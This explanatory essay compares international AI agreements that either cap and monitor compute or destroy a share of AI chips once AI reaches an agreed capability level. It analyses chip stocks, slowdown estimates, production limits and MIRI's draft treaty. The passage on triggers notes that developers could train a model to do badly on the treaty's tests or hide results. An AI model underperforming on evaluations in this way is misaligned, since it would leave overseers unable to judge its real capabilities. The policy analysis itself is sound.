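# Capping AI computing power or destroying AI chips: two kinds of international agreement compared

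## AI chips and two ways to limit them by agreement

States that want to slow the development of dangerous artificial intelligence could agree to limit the specialised chips that companies use to build and run large AI models. Such an agreement could take two forms. Under a comprehensive deal, the parties cap their computing power or restrict what they do with it, accept monitoring, and keep using the remaining chips for approved tasks such as safety research and ordinary business. Under a destruction deal, each party destroys a set share of its chips once AI reaches an agreed level of ability. In the simplest version, nobody monitors the remaining chips.

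Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the United States and China could verify some deals to slow AI, despite the common objection that they could never verify any. An inspector can easily confirm that a chip has been destroyed, but it is much harder to confirm that a working chip is not helping to build a stronger model. Greenblatt thought a comprehensive deal would probably be better than destruction if the parties executed it well, because the chips could still be used for safety research or ordinary economic activity. But the cruder deal still seemed worth having to him, and the two sides could check it. Each country would first need a fairly good idea of how many chips the other's developers control, since a promise to destroy half of an unknown number means little. He thought such a count was feasible though not trivial, and worth starting now.

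### What the chips do and why a treaty would aim at them

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of large AI models. Most of that arithmetic can run in parallel, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that chips designed for parallel work do it far more efficiently than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are others. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry's hardware, estimated most of the figures in this section from company accounts, customs data, analysts' reports and satellite images.

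Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, the developer makes or improves a model by giving it examples or tasks and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it according to the results. Inference is running a finished model to do work, such as answering a customer's question.

"Compute", short for computing power, can mean either the stock of chips that somebody holds or the amount of calculation that goes into a task. For the second, engineers count floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). By way of illustration, a single H100 at that speed would need some 8,000 years for the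 job, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. (Real runs take longer, because chips in a data centre rarely reach the speed on the specification sheet.)

The stock of AI chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI describes the unit as an imperfect proxy.

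AI chips are among the best targets for a treaty to limit AI. Algorithms spread when people change companies, and a thief can copy a trained model, but chips are physical objects that very few firms make and few own. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the advanced ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

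Owners also tend to pack the chips into buildings that are hard to hide. The largest by compute, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 96 large AI data centres through satellite images and permits. It estimated their total power capacity, including cooling, at 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. However, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the 86 sites surveyed as of September held an estimated 44% of global AI compute, so more than half was elsewhere.

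Sales records could close much of that gap. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), both at the Center for AI Safety, propose that the big chip makers hand over detailed production and sales records, and that auditors compare these with the compute that each visible project declares. They believe the United States and China could then be confident of how many chips exist, although published estimates of some makers' output still disagree widely.

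### Three uses of one chip

Counting chips is enough for an agreement that only requires destroying them. A comprehensive agreement is harder to apply because a developer can use the same chip for three purposes. It can advance capabilities, producing models that can do more than earlier ones. It can do safety research, finding out whether a model behaves as its makers intend and correcting it where it does not. It can also sell services to customers. The comprehensive agreement restricts the first use and protects the other two, so somebody has to tell them apart.

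Safety research and work on more capable models both involve training and inference, so that distinction does not separate them. Safety researchers train models, for example to make them refuse dangerous requests, and a team that wants a more capable model spends a good deal of its compute on inference.

Suppose 10,000 chips run a model on programming problems overnight. If a software firm has ordered the code, this is an economic service. If researchers plan to check the results for signs that the model cheats on its tests, it is safety research. If the developer plans to grade the answers and train the next model on the ones that worked, it advances capabilities. In each case, the same chips run the same model on the same kind of problem and draw roughly the same power. Only the use of the output differs, and the developer might even sell the code and then train on it.

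Actual fleets are mixed in this way. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes AI developers that use large fleets of these chips for research, training and serving customers. OpenAI's fleet alone came to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Working from public documents, Epoch AI's analysts tried to separate the compute that Google DeepMind and Meta spend on frontier AI from the compute that supports their parent companies' core business, such as recommending advertisements. They concluded that the distinction "is not necessarily a clean one". An inspector with access to the companies' job logs and staff would know far more, and Choussat and Khoja argue that such an inspector could enforce quite fine distinctions. But the inspector would have to rely on those logs and staff, because the distinctions can't be drawn from the hardware alone.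 Greenblatt's destruction deal avoids this difficulty, but it loses whatever safety research and services the destroyed chips would have supported.

### How many chips there are, and where

Epoch AI last stated a world total directly in January 2026, when its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That figure is already out of date. In a later estimate of chip smuggling, Epoch AI equated 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million.

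The stock has grown fast since then. It tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The computing power of new chips sold each quarter, as distinct from the total stock, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026. This growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

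A rough projection can illustrate how quickly new chips would replace destroyed ones. If the stock tripled in 2025, two thirds of the chips in it at the end of the year had arrived that year. If 2.5 times as many arrive in 2026, the stock would grow from 15–22 million to about 40–60 million by December. At that pace, if a deal destroyed half of the world's chips but left the factories running, new chips would replace the loss within about six months. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

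The effect of a cap also depends on the unit used to measure computing power. Epoch AI has built a second index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, which affect how fast a chip can run a finished model. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that capped only H100-equivalents would have missed much of that growth.

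Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, published in October 2026, suggests that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, with the remaining 18% or so elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Part of the gap arises because the lower figure excludes smuggled chips, which make up about a third of all the compute in China on Epoch AI's median estimate. Neither figure includes the chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

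The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes a more lopsided split. Its Plan A is a detailed proposal for a comprehensive deal that would take effect around 2030. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the national shares of compute that the plan assumes just before the deal: 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for other countries. These are assumptions in a scenario, so they don't contradict Epoch AI's measurements, but the difference is large enough to affect a negotiation. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China under Epoch AI's shares, and ten times as much under the AI Futures Project's.

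The gap could widen because China produces few AI chips itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. By any of these figures, most of the chips that a deal would cap or destroy are in the United States.

### Where diplomacy stands

Public reports up to late November 2026 show no negotiations on either kind of agreement. The nearest thing to a demand for one came on 28 July, when more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, which did not yet call for a treaty. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for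 reporting incidents. Both governments announced that they would "exchange views on risks and benefits", in statements that match except that Washington uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover shared practices for testing models before release, human control and alerts about serious incidents, with no mention of a limit on chips or compute. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the same day Trump told the Asia-Pacific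 summit there that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counts chips and American export controls among the big disputes that the meeting left open.

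## A deal to destroy chips when AI reaches an agreed level

Greenblatt describes his destruction deal in one sentence and points readers to a post titled "Cull the GPUs" by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips such as Nvidia's H100.) The title fits the deal, in which the parties destroy some of their chips once and leave the rest alone. Kokotajlo prefers a comprehensive deal, though. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he calls that deal, Plan A, the least bad plan he is aware of.

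Greenblatt's sentence is too vague for any government to sign. A treaty would have to specify the share of chips each party must destroy, the total that share is based on, whose chips count toward that total, and what happens to chips made afterwards. It would also need a capability trigger, which is the level of AI ability at which parties must destroy the chips. The share is the easiest of these terms to write down, but it may matter less than the rule on new chips.

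### Half of which chips?

A treaty to destroy a share of each owner's chips would have to measure that share by computing power, in H100-equivalents, rather than by number of chips. Suppose a company owns a million H100s and a million of Google's newer TPUv7s, each worth about 2.3 H100s. If the treaty required it to destroy half its chips by number, the company would scrap the H100s and lose only 30% of its computing power. Every other owner would also scrap its weakest chips first. Even with H100-equivalents, owners could keep the chips with the best memory and communication speed, which the unit doesn't measure.

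How many chips the deal destroys depends heavily on the date they are counted. Suppose a deal is signed at the end of 2026 and its trigger comes eighteen months later, in mid-2028. If each party's total stock doubles every nine months, which is Epoch AI's figure for new sales, it will have quadrupled by then. A party that must destroy 90% of what it held at signing would destroy less than a quarter of its chips and keep 3.1 times as many as it had at signing. If it must instead destroy 90% of what it holds at the trigger, it would keep only 0.4 times as many.

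Counting chips when AI reaches the agreed level also gives each party less reason to stockpile beforehand, since it would keep only one in ten of the extra chips it buys. But the parties then need a new count at a tense moment, and any chips one side misses add directly to what the other has left.

Greenblatt refers to the chips that each country's developers control, but control could be judged by location, ownership or use. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider, the chips are in a country that has not signed the deal, belong to an American company and are used by a Chinese one. Ownership is probably the easiest to audit, because a few companies own most of the chips. But if only ownership counted, a developer could give up its own chips and rent others from a country outside the deal.

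Countries outside the deal could end up with a large share of the remaining computing power. In the AI Futures Project's split, the United States starts with 80 units, China with 8 and everyone else with 12. A 90% cull would leave the United States and China with 8.8 units between them, while everyone else would still have 12. A bilateral deal with such a deep cut would therefore need more signatories, or rules on renting computing power from third countries. This matters much less with a 50% cut, since the United States alone would keep 40 units.

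The parties need a minimum cluster size below which they do not count chips. One model is the draft treaty outlined in *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international ban on building superintelligence. The draft covers clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or more. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and it chose the draft's thresholds to exclude most household and personal use. A deal to destroy chips could probably set a higher minimum, because it only has to cover most of the computing power.

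The parties could also move the chips to known places before the trigger. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would gather chips in declared facilities so that inspectors can monitor their use or confirm that they are switched off. The commentary adds that this would make the chips easier to destroy if a party kept violating the treaty. Gathering the chips beforehand would also help with Greenblatt's deal, in which all parties destroy chips as a matter of course rather than as a punishment.

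### Equal percentages and unequal stocks

If both sides destroy the same percentage of their chips, the ratio between them stays the same and the absolute gap shrinks. On the AI Futures Project's figures for shares of computing power, destroying 50% would take the United States from 80 units to 40 and China from 8 to 4, narrowing the gap from 72 units to 36. Destroying 90% would leave them with 8 and 0.8, a gap of 7.2, and the ratio would still be ten to one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, puts the shares at 75% for the United States and 15% for China, which would make the ratio five to one before and after.

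If both countries destroyed an equal percentage of their chips, the United States would destroy far more. With 80 units of compute to China's 8, it would scrap ten chips for every one that China scrapped, and American senators might well question that. But the alternatives are harder to win support for. If each side destroyed 8 units, China would have none left while the United States still had 72. If both came down to a common ceiling of 4 units, the United States would give up 95% of its compute and China half, and the American lead in hardware would be gone. An equal percentage at least lets both governments tell their publics that the balance has not changed.

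The effect of a constant compute ratio on a race depends on how compute turns into progress. If a country with a tenth of the compute advances at a fixed fraction of the leader's speed, slowing both by the same factor lengthens the leader's lead. If both progress five times slower, a one-year lead becomes a five-year lead, and the leader could use some of that time to be more cautious.

Absolute amounts matter too, because some projects need a minimum amount of compute. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the United States held 80% of them and China 8%, destroying 90% of each country's chips would leave the United States with about 1.76 million, hardly more than OpenAI alone had at that date, and China with about 176,000. At peak speed, 176,000 H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in less than three weeks, though in practice it would take somewhat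 longer. So even a 90% cut would leave the weaker party able to train a model of the 2025 generation.

### How much a cull would slow AI research

Tom Davidson of Forethought reports an AI Futures Project estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that do AI research. Davidson uses the estimate to argue that building up compute during a pause is dangerous, because a race would go much faster if the pause ended. Applied in reverse, it is also the most useful published estimate of how much destroying chips would slow an intelligence explosion.

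If ten times the compute gives five times the speed, then speed grows with compute raised to the power of 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5. A party that keeps a fraction r of its chips slows down by a factor of (1/r)^0.7:

- Destroying 50% slows the explosion by 2^0.7, or about 1.6 times.
- Destroying 90% slows it about 5 times.
- Destroying 99% slows it about 25 times.

Most of the slowdown comes from destroying chips beyond the first half. Destroying the first half slows research by a factor of only 1.6, rather than 2, because the remaining chips go to the most valuable experiments.

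These figures are for research that AI systems have already taken over. Today people still choose the research questions and supervise much of the work, so the estimate does not apply to destroying chips in 2026. It also comes from a discussion of adding compute to an already large stock, and the same relationship between compute and progress may not hold at lower amounts. Below some amount of compute, a developer might be unable to train a frontier model at all, and progress would then slow by more than the formula suggests.

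The exponent is also disputed. A report of July 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even after AI research is automated and millions of virtual researchers are available. Some steps have to wait for others, however many researchers there are. If that is right, the extra virtual researchers that a larger stock of chips can run speed up research less than the AI Futures Project supposes, and removing them slows it less. Suppose ten times the compute gave only three times the speed. A 90% cull would then slow automated research by a factor of 3, and a 50% cull by a factor of about 1.4. If progress instead depended entirely on experiments that use up compute, speed might be proportional to compute, and the same culls would slow research by factors of 10 and 2. A negotiator could reasonably expect a 90% cull to slow automated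 research by a factor of 3 to 10 until the chips are replaced.

### How quickly new chips would undo it

New production would soon replace the destroyed chips. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every nine months, factories make as many chips in that time as existed at the start. Even if the parties destroyed every AI chip on Earth, production on that trend would restore the original total in nine months. Replacing 90% of the stock would take a little over eight months, and replacing half would take a little over five.

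A world that destroyed 90% of its chips would still be behind when it regained its original stock, because the stock would have kept growing without the deal. After nine months, it would have 1.1 times the original stock, compared with 2 times without a deal. By the formula above, automated research would then run about 1.5 times slower than without the deal. After eighteen months, the stocks would be 3.1 and 4 times the original, and research would run only 1.2 times slower.

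The table below shows how this would affect an intelligence explosion that would have taken one year if the stock had kept growing on trend. The figures are illustrative and assume that the AI Futures Project's relation holds at every moment and that the chips are destroyed on the first day.

| Share destroyed | Slowdown while the chips are gone | Time until new chips replace them | Length of the explosion if factories keep their pace | Length if no new chips arrive |
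|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | – | 12 months | 17 months |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 5 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| 90% | 5 times | 8 months | 16 months | 7 years |
| 99% | 25 times | 9 months | 17 months | 35 years |

With the factories running, a 90% cull delays the end of the explosion by between four and five months. Going on to destroy 99% adds only a couple of weeks. Halting new chips and destroying nothing at all adds about five months, slightly more than the 90% cull does, and no owner has to destroy anything. The two measures together turn one year into seven. (Nobody should take the 35 years in the last row literally. Over such a period better algorithms would overtake any calculation about chips.)

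Replacement could take longer if investors ordered fewer chips after seeing a government destroy theirs, especially if they feared it would happen again. It could also take longer if chip production grew more slowly than it has recently. On the other hand, the data centres would still have their power and cooling, so new chips could be installed as soon as they arrived. The stock also tripled in 2025, which is faster than the calculation assumes.

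The new chips would also go to some countries more than others. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that China depends on the West for over 90% of its AI compute capacity and that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year. If the United States and China each destroyed 90% of their chips and production continued, the United States could restock its data centres from Nvidia and Google, while China would depend on what the US government allowed it to buy. The equal ratio that the deal rests on would probably last only a few months. China would therefore have good reason to refuse a deal that destroyed chips but let production continue, whatever its concerns about the speed of AI research.

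### Stopping the factories as well

A cull has a lasting effect only if new chips are also limited. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion about a different arrangement, in which countries destroy each other's data centres as a penalty for breaking a deal. He argues that they would also have to destroy the chip factories, or the violator could quickly rebuild. He would rather ban the construction of more compute and more factories in advance, then let capabilities rise slowly through better software. The table gives his proposal some support, because a production limit does about as much as a very deep cull and leaves existing chips in use. But his ban is meant to allow slow progress with a constant stock of chips, so a government that thinks the existing stock is already too large would still want the cull.

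Holding factories to 5% of their output at the time of the cull would be strict enough for most purposes, because on the nine-month trend they would need almost twenty years to replace a 90% loss. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short forum post, considers a 95% cut in production lasting a few years. It raises the possibility that the heads of the chip companies would agree to this voluntarily. A commenter replies that this amounts to asking Nvidia to stop functioning as a business, and that any company that refused would profit enormously. The reply seems right about voluntary action, but it is also a good argument for a treaty, which would bind all the companies at once.

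AI researcher David Krueger goes much further in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (April 2026). He wants governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He thinks the supply chain is suited to this because it depends on so few firms. TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of the most advanced chips, needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and ASML needs lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and China's SMIC is further behind.

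Under Krueger's scheme, governments could buy out the companies and pay people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. They could also monitor people who had worked in the industry to make sure nobody set up a secret factory. Krueger thinks this would avoid a choice between mass surveillance and uncontrolled AI, because once the chips are gone, inspectors would not need to track how everyone uses them. Greenblatt reasons the same way.

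The proposals differ in other respects. Greenblatt would destroy part of the stock of chips once, after a trigger. Krueger would remove as much of the stock as governments can find, along with the means of replacing it, and would not wait for a trigger. He warns that the measure becomes less effective with time, because chipmaking knowledge spreads, more advanced chips are already in circulation, and models that anyone can download keep getting stronger. This is a serious argument against tying destruction to a future level of AI, since the number of chips to find may double with every nine months of waiting.

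Krueger does not say how much of the chip industry he would close or which production lines would survive. One reader asked whether he means to shut down TSMC entirely, given that he seems to expect smartphones and laptops to stay in production. TSMC makes chips for those too. A treaty would need a performance or memory threshold to separate AI chips from all others, and designers would have a strong incentive to build chips that fall just under it.

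Another variant lies between Krueger's and the simple cull. A member of the Lightcone team that worked on *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that contains Plan A, describes it in the discussion of the scenario and calls it "Plan A*". Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute but let research on algorithms continue. He thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, though he gives no calculation. *AI 2040* also includes a long shutdown, Plan S, which a member of the AI Futures Project team says in the same discussion might even be better than Plan A.

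All of these broaden the destruction deal. Inspectors can leave once they confirm that a party has crushed its chips, but a production limit requires somebody to monitor the factories for years. It also involves other governments, above all those of Taiwan and the Netherlands. Monitoring a handful of factories is still far easier than judging what millions of working chips are doing, so the deal keeps much of its advantage. But Greenblatt's phrase "easy to enforce" applies to the destruction itself, which on its own gains a few months.

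### What the trigger would measure

Two milestones that the AI Futures Project uses in its forecasts show how a trigger might be defined. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Automated Coder is a much better trigger, because by the second milestone it is probably too late to destroy the chips.

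The definition is clear enough for a forecast, but it has a weakness as a treaty clause because it depends on what a company would choose in a hypothetical situation. An inspector could only ask the managers, who would know that they might lose most of their chips if they answered honestly.

So the treaty would need a test that stands in for the definition. The usual candidate is the time horizon reported by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Forecasters also use a stricter version requiring 80% success. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of about three years. By April he had lowered that to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Two rival governments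 would not find it easy to agree on a number when someone who helped define the milestone changed his own by a factor of three within a few months.

They might then disagree about the measurement. In June 2026 METR gave three figures for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR did not regard them as robust, and it had already warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The highest figure is roughly 24 times the lowest, which is about eighteen months of progress at Kokotajlo's estimate of one doubling every four months. If a treaty had set its trigger at 40 hours, one government could have cited METR's higher figures to demand the destruction of the chips that summer, and the other could have cited the lowest to argue that the trigger was more than half a year away.

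The set-up of a test can matter as much as the scoring. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. Both results are valid, but the foundation treats the lower one as the fair comparison between models. For a treaty about danger, the higher one is surely more relevant, because a developer that wanted to use the model for AI research would give it the best software available. The trigger would then depend on how hard somebody had tried to get the most out of the model, and a party that wanted to avoid the trigger would have no reason to try.

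OpenAI itself judged whether the same model's hacking abilities had reached "Critical", a level in the company's safety framework. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level. Two days later it began to release the model to selected customers, with restrictions. A treaty that took effect when a developer "cannot rule out" the level would have applied more than three weeks earlier than one that required a finding. The cautious wording seems better for a trigger, since evidence about a new model is always incomplete. But it would also produce more false alarms, and destroyed chips cannot be recovered. OpenAI might also have been slower to disclose its doubts in August if that had put most of its chips at risk.

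### Who pulls the trigger, and who is caught by it

Governments could have a joint body, rather than developers, decide whether AI has reached the agreed level. MIRI's draft treaty has an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, that acts by unanimous consensus. If such a council had to confirm that AI had reached the level, either country could block the decision. If one country could declare it alone, the country that had fallen behind in AI would be tempted to do so early. Outside experts might decide instead, but both governments would have to let them test the strongest unreleased models, which are among each side's most valuable secrets.

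Someone has to know what the models running on working chips can do. Verifying this is much more intrusive than counting destroyed chips, and it brings back part of the problem that destruction was supposed to avoid.

The treaty could oblige each party to destroy chips only when its own developers reach the level. If one side got there first, it would have to destroy chips while the other kept its full stock until it reached the same level. If the United States started with 80 units of compute and China with 8, destroying 90% of the American chips would leave each country with 8. It is hard to imagine the United States signing that. So the trigger would probably have to bind both sides as soon as either one reached the level. China might then have to destroy its chips because of an American model that it does not possess and perhaps cannot examine. It could still accept if it feared the next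 American model more than it valued its own chips.

Under either rule, a developer about to reach the level has reasons to conceal it. It could delay the tests, keep the model for internal use and publish results from a weaker one, or train the model to do badly on the treaty's tests in particular. A developer that wanted to stay within the letter of the deal could stop just short of the level. To some extent the other parties want this, since a developer that holds its models back has slowed down. But it would keep buying chips while it waited, and might have several times as much compute by the time it reached the level. Specialists call this build-up a compute overhang.

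A fixed date would remove these incentives, because there would be no result to hide. But the parties would have to guess when AI will reach the agreed level, and forecasts can change by more than a year within months. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. A cull set for late 2029 based on Kokotajlo's January forecast would be more than a year late according to his April one. The parties could instead set a latest date for the cull and let a capability trigger bring it forward. Neither Greenblatt nor Krueger proposes this, but it would at least limit what a developer could gain by hiding its results.

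Even if the trigger works perfectly, the parties must still destroy the chips, which is the hardest step. The chips will be worth more than ever, because AI will just have become able to do more valuable work with them. Davidson, writing about a similar change of course, expects people to be very reluctant to destroy large numbers of data centres and factories, and notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips. Each side would also prefer the other to go first. Destroying the chips in small matched batches, with inspectors from both countries present, would make going first less risky but give opponents more time to stop the process.

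The model that triggered the destruction of chips would survive it, because a developer can copy a trained model to ordinary storage in minutes or hours and load it again on whatever chips remain. If 90% of chips were destroyed, the developer could run about a tenth as many copies, each as capable as before. If the model can do AI research, those copies could continue it. The parties could promise to delete the model, but no inspector can confirm that every copy is gone. They therefore have to set the trigger well below the level of AI they fear. On the arithmetic above, destroying 90% of chips while the factories keep running would give them only four or five extra months between that trigger and the end of an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year.

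## A deal to cap computing power and allow approved uses

A comprehensive deal leaves most AI chips running, so its effect depends on the limits it sets. A "compute cap" can limit any of four things: the number of operations in one training run, the total stock of chips, the growth of that stock, or the kinds of work the chips may be used for. A developer can obey one of these limits and still do what the other three would forbid.

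### Four limits on one developer

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and runs them at half their peak speed. If a treaty limits each training run to 10^24 FLOP, the developer reaches the limit in under three hours. It can't train a very large model, but it can start another run immediately and finish about 3,000 in a year, perhaps to test new training methods. It can also buy more chips and run as many copies of its existing models as the chips can hold.

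If the treaty instead freezes the developer's stock at 100,000 chips, the developer can use them all to train one model. In a year, the chips could perform about 3×10^27 FLOP, six times the computation used to train Grok 4.

Under a limit on growth, a developer could still start the same training run on the day the treaty takes effect as it could the day before. The limit would take effect gradually. If a developer with 100,000 chips could add 10% to its stock each year, it would have about 133,000 after three years, compared with 1.6 million if it had doubled its stock every nine months.

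The treaty could also let the developer run finished models but forbid it to train new ones. The developer could then own ten million chips and keep buying more. It could get better results from a finished model without training it further by improving the software around it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. This limit also works only if inspectors can tell training from other uses.

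### MIRI's draft: small training runs and a ban on some research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by members of MIRI's governance team, sets out in full the kind of ban that MIRI wants. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. The paper cites two earlier agreements that set numerical limits on weapons as precedents for a cap on AI training. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

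The central rule bans training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A developer that wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first give a joint technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. Developers need no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

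A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of a finished model. Without it, a developer could use a training run just under the main limit to improve a model that predates the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and anyone can download many of them. The parties could not recall those copies, but Scher and colleagues think the parties could prevent large modifications to them.

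The main limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much computation, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. The limit is set low partly because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. The draft uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP four years from now would be as good as one trained with 8×10^25 FLOP today. The limit would therefore become looser every year unless the parties lowered it or stopped the research. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

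Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose to cap how much computation goes into a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

#### Where the chips may be

To enforce the limits on training, the parties also control where owners keep their chips. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility. This threshold fits the FLOP limits because 16 H100s at half their peak speed need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore carry out a run that required approval, but a prohibited run would be impractical. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or have a fast enough connection between them, so an owner can't avoid the rule by dividing a large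 cluster on paper.

Each party has 120 days to find its clusters, gather them in declared facilities and register the type, number and location of the chips. A large data centre can stay where it is, and its owner keeps it. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The deadline looks optimistic because, according to the draft, the parties should be able to locate large data centres within days or weeks, but gathering the smaller clusters could take longer, since the parties might need to build more space for them.

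Factories may keep making AI chips. Inspectors track each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and a factory they cannot track must stop making AI chips. Much of this work would have to happen in Taiwan, whose status is one of the most sensitive questions between the two leading parties. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

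An optional clause lets the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the factories make each year, with enough to replace ageing chips and allow a modest expansion. As drafted, the agreement sets a firm limit on training runs, but the world's stock of chips could keep growing at its present pace until both governments chose to slow it.

#### What people may still do

The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and the design of more efficient ones. The technical body decides which of this research countries may allow under monitoring and which they must ban. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance AI's general abilities.

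Scher and colleagues recognise that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue for it here because AI improves through both more computation and better algorithms, so if only one were limited, progress could continue through the other. They are especially worried about sudden algorithmic jumps, after which a previously safe FLOP limit might no longer be safe. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress in a single step.

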